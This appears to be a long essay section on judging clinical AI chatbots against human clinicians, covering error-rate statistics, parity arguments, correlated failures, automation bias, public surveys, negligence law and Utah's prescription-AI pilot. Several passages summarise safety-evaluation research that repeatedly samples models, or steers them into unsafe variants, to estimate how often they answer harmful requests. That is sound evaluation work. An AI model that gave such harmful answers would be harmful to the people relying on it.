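A count of severe errors gives them all equal weight. Expected harm weights each error by the chance that it causes harm and by how bad that harm would be. If one chatbot makes 100 severe errors a year, each with a 5% chance of causing a death, we would expect five deaths. If another makes 60, each with a 10% chance, we would expect six, so it is more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors.

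The calculation is only as accurate as those percentages, and nobody has measured them for crisis conversations. A study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, discussed in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), shows that errors can be much more common than injuries. The AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters included an actively harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, but follow-up found that no patient was harmed by it.

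Like NOHARM's overall score, a weighted total can also hide a severe error, so evaluators should report the number of severe errors beside it.

Another option is to measure the expected harm among only the most severe failures. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) recommends limiting this harm, and gives the example of intensive-care models that predict deaths well on average but fail badly for patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. Suppose one system causes 1 unit of harm in each of 100 conversations out of 1,000, and another causes 100 units in a single conversation. Their average harm is the same overall, but in the worst 1% of conversations it is 1 unit for the first system and 10 for the second. The measure reveals severe failures that an overall average would hide, but it is unstable in small tests because it can depend on a single conversation, as it does for the second system.

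### Running each case many times

One run per case can miss a failure. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small open model differed from the majority verdict of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and warned against relying on three runs or fewer.

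Worst-of-k scoring runs each case k times and keeps only the worst answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses a version of it to measure reliability. If a chatbot has the same probability p of failing in every run, the chance of at least one failure in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2% and k is 16, that chance is 28%.

If the chatbot fails at random in 2% of runs, it will fail at least once in 16 runs on 28% of cases. Reporting this worst-of-16 rate as the error rate would be badly misleading, because someone who asks once still faces a 2% risk. The rate is more useful beside the average, since comparing them helps show whether the failures are random. If the chatbot always fails on the same 2% of cases, both rates are 2%, and the remedy is to fix those particular gaps. Random failures require a more consistent system, perhaps with a second check on each answer.

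Almost any model will fail if it is run enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave small open models 313 requests that they should have refused. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests when they gave their single most likely answer. But the two models differed after 10,000 tries per request, when Llama had answered harmfully at least once on 74% of the requests and Qwen on 64%.

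Worst-of-k scores are also hard to compare with human scores. A counselor who answers the same message 16 times will remember the earlier answers, and comparing the worst of 16 AI answers with one human answer is unfair to the AI.

### Starting from earlier evidence

A Bayesian estimate combines the test result with a prior, which describes what the evaluator believed about the error rate before the test. One convenient kind of prior works like imaginary earlier data. If the prior is equivalent to *a* errors in *m* cases, and the test finds *x* errors in *n* cases, the estimated rate is (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*m* + *n*). Unlike the rule of three, the Bayesian method gives a best estimate as well as an upper limit. The table shows the estimates after 150 crises without a severe error.

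| Prior | Equivalent to | Estimated rate | Expected errors in 5,000 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1 error in 2 cases | 0.66% | 33 |
| Jeffreys prior, another "neutral" choice | 0.5 errors in 1 case | 0.33% | 17 |
| An earlier version's results | 2 errors in 100 cases | 0.80% | 40 |
| A confident developer | 1 error in 10,000 cases | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, but one gives an estimate twice as large as the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this point and argues for openly using real prior information, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

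Even candidly reported results from an earlier version help only if the new version fails in similar ways, and an update can introduce new faults. The prior in the last row is so strong that if the chatbot had made two severe errors in the 150 crises, a measured rate of 1.3%, the confident developer's estimate would still be only 0.03%. Evaluators should show the result under several priors, including a sceptical one. If the verdict changes with the prior, the test was too small to decide the question.

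### Extrapolating from commoner failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They start with the chance, however small, that each test query produces a bad answer. They then take the ten riskiest queries, plot a transformed version of their risks against how rare such queries are, and fit a straight line. Extending the line predicts the risk of the worst query among many thousands more.

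For one group of harmful behaviors, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes in that experiment, 72% were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. That accuracy is useful for a warning but too coarse for most comparisons with people. For the example service, which makes 100 severe errors a year, an estimate that was off by a factor of ten would be 10 or 1,000.

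The method assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when future queries differ. A chatbot tested on adults' messages could receive messages from thousands of teenagers after release, and the forecast would not account for them.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which applies the logic of an enriched sample to the AI's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives bad answers, then reweight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a dangerous answer 30% of the time, and the original is 3,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with just 500 samples.

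The estimate applies to one exact message. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so evaluators still need to test a wide range of messages. The method also requires access to the model's internals and an automated judge that recognizes every kind of bad answer. Like an enriched test, the method can't count a failure that never appears in the sample. If the unsafe version often gives reckless advice but rarely fails to ask about suicide, a practical number of samples may miss that omission.

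*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it does not require building an unsafe version. The method devotes more of its sampling to half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. It should work best when failures build up gradually, and may work poorly when an answer looks fine until the last sentence or leaves out one vital question.

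Some methods wrongly estimate the probability of the rarest events as zero, which is falsely reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. It reports that an earlier method often makes this error for the rarest targets because it searches for inputs that trigger the event and finds none.

All of these methods make it easier to study the AI, but not people. Researchers can't create an unsafe version of a counselor or restart a counselor's answer from the middle of a sentence. A developer might therefore learn that a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries and still have only a few hundred human answers to compare it with.

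## Whether matching the average clinician is enough

Suppose a large, careful test finds that the chatbot makes severe errors exactly as often as the average counselor. The chatbot has then reached parity, meaning its severe-error rate is no higher than that of the average clinician doing the same task. We can't settle with statistics whether parity is good enough, because that depends on what would be lost by waiting for a better AI and on what an average rate leaves out.

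### The case for parity

If an AI makes severe errors no more often than the clinicians it replaces, patients as a group are no less safe, and they may gain a service that responds immediately at any hour. A stricter standard would delay any such benefit, because patients would keep receiving the existing care until a better AI arrived.

The invented figures for the example service illustrate how much harm a stricter standard can do. Suppose a regulator demands the 1% error rate of the best quarter of counselors, and the developer needs three years to reduce the chatbot's error rate from 2% to 1%. If everyone in crisis reaches an average counselor during those years, the delay leads to 75 additional severe errors, since counselors make 125 a year and the chatbot would have made 100. If people have only the care otherwise available, which fails 650 times a year, the delay leads to 1,650 additional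 failures.

The strict bar could still do more good than harm if the developer would otherwise have left the chatbot at 2%. It would then prevent 50 errors a year from the fourth year on. At that rate, it would take 18 months to make up for the 75 errors and 33 years to make up for the 1,650 failures. So part of the dispute over parity is about whether developers keep improving a product that is already on sale.

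Rowe adds that 70% of the digital technologies in Britain's NHS have no documented safety assurance, yet this causes no comparable concern. This inconsistency is at least as good a reason to examine the existing software as it is to relax the rules for AI.

### The case for a lower bar

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that relying on an AI that is less accurate than clinicians can be permissible, and sometimes even obligatory, for reasons of speed and cost. They deliberately choose a hard case for their view, an AI that diagnoses deadly diseases with no human involved, and compare it with the best clinician who is reasonably available.

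Speed matters when delay does great harm and needless treatment does little. In sepsis, for example, each hour of delay raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. An AI called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before its signs appear. A less accurate AI could still save more people if it acted earlier.

| For 100 patients | Clinicians | Faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 80 |
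| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Missed cases, all fatal | 5 | 10 |
| Cases found too late, all fatal | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths | 15 | 10 |

(Mainz and colleagues describe all 100 patients as having sepsis, but the false alarms make sense only if some of them don't.)

The example is persuasive, but it discredits accuracy as the measure; it doesn't show that an AI should be allowed to make severe errors more often than clinicians do. A diagnosis that comes too late to save the patient is itself a severe error of omission. When those errors are counted, the clinicians make 15 severe errors and the AI makes 10, so the AI does better than parity requires.

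The condition about needless treatment also needs checking patient by patient. Mainz and colleagues say that antibiotics and intravenous fluids have no significant side effects for individuals, but a sepsis alert called for giving fluid to a patient of Adam Hart's whose kidneys could not clear it.

There is evidence that early warnings help. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients monitored by a warning system called CONCERN had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and left hospital more than half a day sooner on average. But CONCERN works alongside nurses, so this result is weak evidence of how a less accurate AI would perform alone.

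The argument from cost is that a cheaper service frees money for other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could save Singapore about $15 million a year on diabetic screening by 2050 without losing accuracy. If accuracy falls, they require the savings to produce a larger medical benefit elsewhere. They acknowledge that many philosophers would reject letting some people's stomach cancers go unnoticed so that many more people's broken ankles heal slightly better.

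Suppose a crisis line that handles 5,000 crises a year replaces its counselors with a cheap chatbot, which raises the rate of severe errors from 2.5% to 3%. That adds 25 severe errors a year. Suppose also that the savings pay for counselors to reach people who would otherwise reach nobody, which lowers each person's risk of failure from 20% to 2.5%. The crisis line then comes out ahead if the counselors reach at least 143 more people a year (25 ÷ 0.175). The argument fails if the savings go to shareholders or cover a deficit in the city's budget, so it is much stronger for a health service that controls its whole budget than for a company that keeps the savings.

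### The case for a higher bar

A crisis line can't quickly make all its counselors as good as its best, but a developer can give every user the best version of a chatbot at once. If a second check on each answer would halve the chatbot's 100 severe errors at little cost, leaving it out exposes 50 people a year to errors the developer could easily have prevented, and the fact that counselors make 125 doesn't excuse that. Supporters of parity can accept this and reply that it justifies fixing defects that are easy to fix, whatever the error rate, which is different from holding every chatbot to a stricter standard than parity.

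Uncertainty is a better reason to ask for more than parity. If a test finds the same error rate for the chatbot and the counselors, the chatbot's true rate is about as likely to be above the counselors' as below it. Tests also leave out situations that nobody thought of. Counselors have met many of these at work, while a new chatbot will meet them for the first time after release. Requiring the chatbot to beat the counselors by some margin is therefore sensible even for someone who thinks parity is enough, and the margin can shrink as evidence from real use accumulates.

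The most serious objection to parity is that two services with the same average error rate can carry very different risks.

### One disastrous year in fifty

Two hypothetical services each handle 5,000 crises a year. At the first, clinicians make about 100 severe errors every year. At the second, an AI makes none in 49 years out of 50. In the remaining year, it makes a severe error in all 5,000 crises, perhaps because an update has stopped it from recognizing suicidal messages. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault produces the same error in many cases. Both services average 100 severe errors a year, so the AI has reached parity with the clinicians.

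| Over 50 years | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in a typical year | 100 | 0 |
| Severe errors in the worst year | About 120 | 5,000 |
| Total severe errors | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People failed again on a second try | 100 | 5,000 |

A death is as bad for the person who dies, and for the family, whether it happens alone or among thousands. It is therefore hard to defend calling the AI worse, as some people would, simply because its deaths come in one disaster instead of being scattered. Someone who doesn't know which year their crisis will come faces a 2% risk from either service. If the clinicians made 110 severe errors a year instead of 100, choosing them just to avoid a disaster would mean 500 more severe errors over the 50 years.

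The practical reasons are stronger. The last row of the table counts the people whom each service never helps, assuming that everyone who meets a severe error tries again soon afterwards. A second counselor, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, fails only 2% of them, while the chatbot fails all of them again because it still has the same fault. The clinicians' total is therefore 100 and the AI's is 5,000, although the two services have identical error rates. A disastrous year also produces about 96 severe errors a week instead of two. That many could overwhelm the hospitals and relatives who normally help such people, and could frighten others away from seeking help.

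Common-cause failures are also very hard to find by testing. In a good year, an evaluator could test 30,000 crises, find no severe errors and apply the rule of three to get an upper limit of 0.01%. The AI's true long-run average is 200 times that limit. The calculation is wrong because the 30,000 crises are independent only while the fault is absent. The evaluator needs to count years instead, and by the same rule, showing that disasters happen less often than once in 50 years would take 150 years without one.

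Clinicians' errors are not fully independent either. A crisis line may train all its counselors from one faulty manual, and the Swiss triage nurses who agreed on the same wrong answers may have learned the same mistakes. But people usually interpret a manual differently, while every copy of a chatbot runs the same software.

The problem grows when many hospitals buy the same product. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than a mix of less precise, independent evaluators, because everyone using the shared rule makes the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model isn't about medicine, but the same could happen if each hospital in a country sensibly chose the most accurate triage AI.

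A second AI from another company may not err independently of the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers give the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain.

### Fixing a fault everywhere at once

Defenders of AI can reasonably reply that a developer can correct every copy of a chatbot overnight, whereas a hospital that discovers a common mistake among its nurses has to retrain them one by one. In the example, a fault that lasts a week instead of a year causes about 96 severe errors. Spread over 50 years, that is about two a year, compared with the clinicians' 100. Even a fault that lasts a month averages about eight a year.

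The reply depends on somebody noticing the fault. Users and staff would quickly notice if a chatbot insulted people, but they could easily miss that it had stopped asking about suicide, because its conversations would be calm and friendly and the people it failed might never complain. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* warns that the risks of AI tools are often difficult to identify, partly because patients often can't see that a tool is in use. Comparing several AIs may not help if they share the fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* observes that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". An unnoticed fault could also last longer than a year. If it lasted three, the AI would average 300 severe errors a year, three times the clinicians' rate.

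Correcting one product may also leave the most widely shared failures in place. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) followed commercial AI services over three years. When Amazon's tool for judging the mood of a text improved on one dataset, none of its 303 newly correct answers were on texts that every competitor had misjudged. When services improved, on average only 10% of the gains were on items that every competitor had got wrong. These systems were older and simpler than today's chatbots, but the finding is a reason not to assume that faults shared by all products disappear as each one improves.

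Clustered errors should count against an AI to the extent that a fault could go unnoticed and leave people without other help. A chatbot whose owner would discover a serious fault within days, and whose users could still reach a counselor, may be safer than clinicians with the same average error rate. If neither is true, matching the clinicians' average error rate is not enough.

### Errors no clinician would make

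Even when an AI's errors are spread evenly over time, they may fall on different patients from those whom clinicians would have failed. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave 300 X-ray images to a commercial AI and to 26 radiologists who had recently passed the examination. On the images that the AI could interpret, it detected 83.6% of the abnormalities and the radiologists detected 84.1%, which is very close to parity. (The AI also raised about twice as many false alarms.)

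The totals were similar, but the AI and the radiologists differed in strange ways on individual images. The AI misread 14 of the 148 images that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly, with 4 misses and 10 false alarms. It missed two broken bones in the foot that all 26 radiologists had seen. It also missed a case of Paget's disease, a bone disorder that its developer had not trained it to recognize. It reported a collapsed lung in a normal X-ray of a child's abdomen, which it should have rejected. But it correctly read 10 of the 20 images that most radiologists misread, including one with a broken wrist bone that none of them had spotted.

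Of the AI's 22 misses, nine were on images that most radiologists also got wrong, and only four were on images that nearly all of them got right. Missing a foot fracture is also rarely a severe error, and the product is several years old.

Newer language models have their own peculiar failures. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on how the errors of clinicians and language models overlap, lists several: inventing content, giving different answers when the same clinical facts appear in a different order, and accepting unsafe premises that they should correct. ChatGPT Health's suicide banner also disappeared when a patient added normal test results, an error that is hard to imagine a nurse making. Tired or burned-out physicians, by contrast, report more major errors, and clinicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently.

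The same paper warns against assuming that human and AI errors are always different. A model trained on clinicians' writing may have absorbed their bad habits, in which case both would make errors for the same reason. But human and AI errors can both be labelled "anchoring", meaning fixation on a first impression, without occurring on the same patients. Evaluators can find out whether the errors overlap only by testing both on the same cases.

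Unfamiliar errors can be useful, because if the chatbot and the counselors fail on different people, each could in principle catch the other's mistakes. But they also complicate the claim that matching the average counselor leaves patients no worse off. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 severe errors and the average counselor makes 125, all affecting different people. Replacing the counselors with the chatbot would then spare 125 people a severe error but make 100 others worse off by exposing them to one.

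A supporter of parity can reply that before any crisis begins, nobody knows who the 100 will be. At that point, the switch lowers each person's risk from 2.5% to 2%, so everyone has reason to accept it. This is a good reply as long as the risk is the same for everyone.

### Errors that fall on one group

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 people in crisis write to the chatbot in their second language, and it makes 60 of its 100 severe errors with them. Suppose also that counselors make severe errors at the same rate with these people as with everyone else.

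| | Crises | Chatbot's errors | Counselors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing in a second language | 500 | 60 (12%) | 12.5 (2.5%) |
| Everyone else | 4,500 | 40 (0.9%) | 112.5 (2.5%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 125 (2.5%) |

The chatbot does better than the counselors overall but almost five times worse for the first group. People in that group have no reason to accept the switch to the chatbot, since they know in advance that it raises their risk.

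*Same child, different risk*, a paper on bias in explanations of childhood obesity, describes growing evidence that leading language models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic biases in medicine. It cites work by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated false claims about racial differences that medicine has abandoned. A second opinion may not help the people affected if it comes from the same algorithm. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where many organizations rely on the same algorithms and the same people get a bad result from all of them.

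Clinicians also treat groups unequally. In California, for example, they under-triage Black patients at a higher rate. An AI could therefore match clinicians overall while making care either more or less fair, and the two have to be compared within each group to tell which.

Large gaps take fewer cases to detect. By the formula for comparing two error rates, distinguishing 12% from 2.5% in the second-language group takes about 110 crises on each side, whereas distinguishing 2% from 2.5% overall takes 13,800. But patients belong to many groups. If an evaluator checks 20 of them, and each independent check has a 5% chance of showing a difference that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false result is 64%. Evaluators should therefore name a few groups in advance, choosing those with a specific reason for concern, and run a second test if any other group shows an unexpected difference.

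### Human checkers who miss the AI's errors

People who check an AI's advice are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Human review is therefore a weaker reason than it may seem for a hospital to accept an AI that only matches the average clinician or does slightly worse.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

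| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and real products may be wrong much less often than 30% of the time. But a checker who has seen 1,000 correct suggestions in a row may be even less alert to an error in the next one.

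*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, notes from the AI pointing out relevant data, both, or neither.

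According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants performed 50–60% better with the AI when its predictions were accurate, and more than 100% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages describe how well participants' concern matched the patients' condition, not the share of emergencies missed. The notes had very little influence, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the AI's prediction. Participants instead followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

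Nearly all the participants were students, and a nurse at a real bedside has more information than a chart provides. But training doesn't seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberately inserted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones.

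Some evidence from live care suggests otherwise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessment into their own notes. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's output from those of physicians who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary consultations, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a dangerous suggestion, since few are likely to have come up.

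A checker also can't correct an answer they never see. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial of an audio chatbot that called in a nurse whenever it detected its own uncertainty. The system failed to flag six of the 40 responses that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful.

In the example service, supervised counselors leave 75 severe errors uncaught each year. The chatbot makes 100, so the supervisor would have to catch at least a quarter of them for the chatbot to do as well. A supervisor who catches 40% of counselors' errors might catch a smaller share of the chatbot's, because its mistakes are less familiar and its sentences are always fluent. If the supervisor caught only 10%, 90 of the chatbot's errors would go uncaught.

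Some physicians conclude that the human checker should be removed. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, keeping a human to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that experts override good advice because they distrust algorithms.

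The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that medicine involves more than diagnostic testing. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because the association represents physicians, while one of Emanuel's coauthors runs a health AI company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

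Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. The evidence is also limited for severe errors, because the 106 experiments measured general performance. A physician who wrongly overrules an AI on 20 minor points but rightly stops one fatal prescription saves a life, even though those decisions lower average performance. Morey, Rayo and Woods rightly propose testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately well and badly. Until somebody has run that test for a particular task, human review should not count in favor of an AI that performs below parity.

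### What people demand of an AI

Most people who answer surveys want clinical AI to do better than clinicians. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. They described how well people perform three tasks and asked how many mistakes an AI should be allowed to make. The table shows the answers for the task in which a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer.

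| Of every 100 patients | Nurse | Physicians' bar for AI | Public's bar for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Non-emergencies referred needlessly | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Answers about sore throats and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram followed a similar pattern. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public responded, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

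No test could show that an AI meets the public's standard of catching 100% of emergencies. Even if an AI caught all 300 emergencies in a test, the result would show only that it catches about 99% or more. An AI also couldn't satisfy the public by referring everybody, because respondents wanted fewer needless referrals than the nurse makes.

The smaller and less formal survey comes from a radiology department in Copenhagen, where a new AI had made an error on its first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked staff at a morning conference what error rate they would accept from people and from AI when reading X-rays for osteoarthritis of the knee. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

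These averages cover 44 people, including secretaries and administrators. Lenskjold and colleagues left out a 45th, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. With that person included, the averages would be about 11.7% and 8.4%, and the gap would shrink from 4.5 points to 3.3. The task is also low-risk, so the figures are a poor guide to what staff would accept for errors that can kill.

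The staff set a stricter error limit for AI than their colleagues could have met. In earlier research, people disagreed with experts on 10–14% of such X-rays, and the AI disagreed with them on 13%. The AI therefore performed about as well as people did. Its error rate was close to the staff's limit for humans but nearly twice their limit for AI.

Other groups set different standards. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI's error rate must match the best-performing dermatologist's. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar research, quotes a view that AI should work "flawlessly", although opinions on the minimum standard varied. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that participants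 preferred AI that performed at least as well as specialists, and that the presence of a clinician made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit involving AI.

Such preferences deserve some weight because patients bear the risk, and they may not use the AI or follow its advice if a health service ignores what they want. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that developers currently set most accuracy targets themselves. The public has a better claim to set them than a company with a product to sell.

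But the Swedish respondents said how many mistakes they would allow, which is different from choosing between an imperfect AI and an imperfect nurse. Suppose an AI refers 90 of 100 emergencies and needlessly refers 50 of 100 other patients. It does better than the nurse on both measures but falls short of the standards both groups set for emergencies. A clinic that kept the nurse for that reason would miss six more emergencies in every hundred, and probably few respondents wanted that.

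It also matters why people are stricter with AI. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive colleagues more easily because they know and like them. That may well explain the poll, but it doesn't justify a stricter bar, because a clinician's popularity doesn't help a patient whose heart attack was missed. A better reason, from the same paper, is that many approved medical AIs are "locked", so they keep making the same mistake on the same image, while a person can learn from it. This would support a stricter bar even if no survey had found a demand for one, but it would not apply to an AI whose developer corrected mistakes promptly.

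The surveys therefore describe a standard without justifying it. They would be stronger evidence if researchers told respondents how the stricter standard could harm patients, and which patients it would harm. Respondents could learn, for example, that the AI catches 90 emergencies and the nurse 84, that the AI might one day fail everyone at once, and that some patients will see nobody if the clinic rejects the AI. People who still preferred the nurse would then be making a choice about their own care, but their choice would not settle what should be offered to someone who has no nurse to see.

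## Setting conditions for release and rules for stopping

Whoever is responsible for a clinical AI has to use its comparison with a human baseline to decide whether to release it, and then whether to keep it in use. The legal standard for judging clinicians doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

### Reasonable competence and average performance

Negligence law compares what a clinician did with what a reasonably competent member of the same profession would have done. This legal standard of care is usually easier to meet than an average, since about half of all counselors perform below the median and few of them are negligent. But it can also be stricter, because a counselor with an excellent record can still be liable for one careless call.

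*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the English rules on medical negligence. Under the Bolam test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the doctor's practice. Since the Bolitho case of 1997, that practice must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a practice that many doctors share. More generally, judges weigh the size of the risk and the seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing that harm and the social value of the activity.

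Courts apply these tests to one decision at a time. Suppose the example service's chatbot keeps referring a suicidal man to a crisis line after he says nobody answers. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable care to prevent that reply. An overall error rate of 2% would be a poor defense if the company could have fixed the problem cheaply. Even a rate of 4% would not prove negligence if nobody could reasonably have done better.

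Scholars disagree about how the law should treat an AI with a better record than doctors. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued that American malpractice law will eventually require hospitals to use AI diagnosis that is demonstrably superior, and that a physician who overrode it would then take a large legal risk. They would change the law to require meaningful participation by physicians, which they admit would be expensive. Berz argues that under English law, a duty to use an AI or follow its advice arises only when an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors know enough about it to make an informed judgment, so better statistics alone are not enough. Berz's view fits better with how English courts reason, since they ask what a doctor could reasonably have understood at the time. But Froomkin and colleagues point out that low prices could push hospitals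 towards relying on AI whatever the courts decide.

Both articles mainly concern doctors who use AI, whereas Utah's regulators had to consider Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI, which would eventually act without a doctor's prior approval. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgment.

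### Three rules for accepting risk

Safety engineers use rules that apply to a whole system. French railways have long required a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Applying this rule to a chatbot requires a human baseline, and the result depends on which baseline is used. The example service's chatbot, with 100 severe errors a year, passes if it replaces average counselors (125 errors) or adds to the care otherwise available (650 failures). It fails if it replaces counselors whose supervisor listens in (75 errors).

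British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means the owner must add a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the second check that would halve the chatbot's severe errors costs $200,000 a year, or $4,000 for each error prevented. The owner would have to add it, however badly counselors perform. Having people spend ten minutes reading each of the 1,000,000 conversations would mean paying about 100 full-time staff. The owner could reasonably refuse to do this, because nearly all of that reading would prevent nothing.

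England's NHS takes a similar approach in two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and a log of hazards with their severity, their likelihood and what the organization did about them. Under the accompanying guidance, a medium risk is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. Neither standard requires an estimate of how often clinicians make the same error. Keeping the log would require the chatbot's owner to think about missed crises before launch, but a team can still rate a likelihood "low" without measuring it. Compliance also seems patchy, judging by Rowe's figure for NHS technologies without documented safety assurance.

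An absolute limit applies to events that must not happen at all. The NHS has a list of "never events", such as operating on the wrong part of the body. Hospitals should always be able to prevent these events because strong safeguards exist. Hospitals still report hundreds a year, so in practice the label means a single event triggers an investigation.

For the chatbot, the list could include encouraging suicide and supplying a method. It should leave out failing to notice that someone is suicidal, because no known safeguard reliably prevents that, and a service with two severe errors a week would always be under investigation. A chatbot that tells even one user to go ahead with suicide should be paused, even though human counselors told four callers to do so in the calls that Mishara and colleagues analyzed. Since no test can show that the true rate is zero, the owner also needs a separate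 filter that blocks such replies.

A regulator can impose all three rules, and probably should, because a chatbot could beat the average counselor and still lack a cheap safeguard.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic shows how a government sets such conditions. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it did not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, though patients who are harmed can still sue.

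The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), says that case reviews will ensure "clinical equivalency" with traditional care. It lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a physician's review, but sets no passing thresholds. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the contract specifies no fixed point at which it should.

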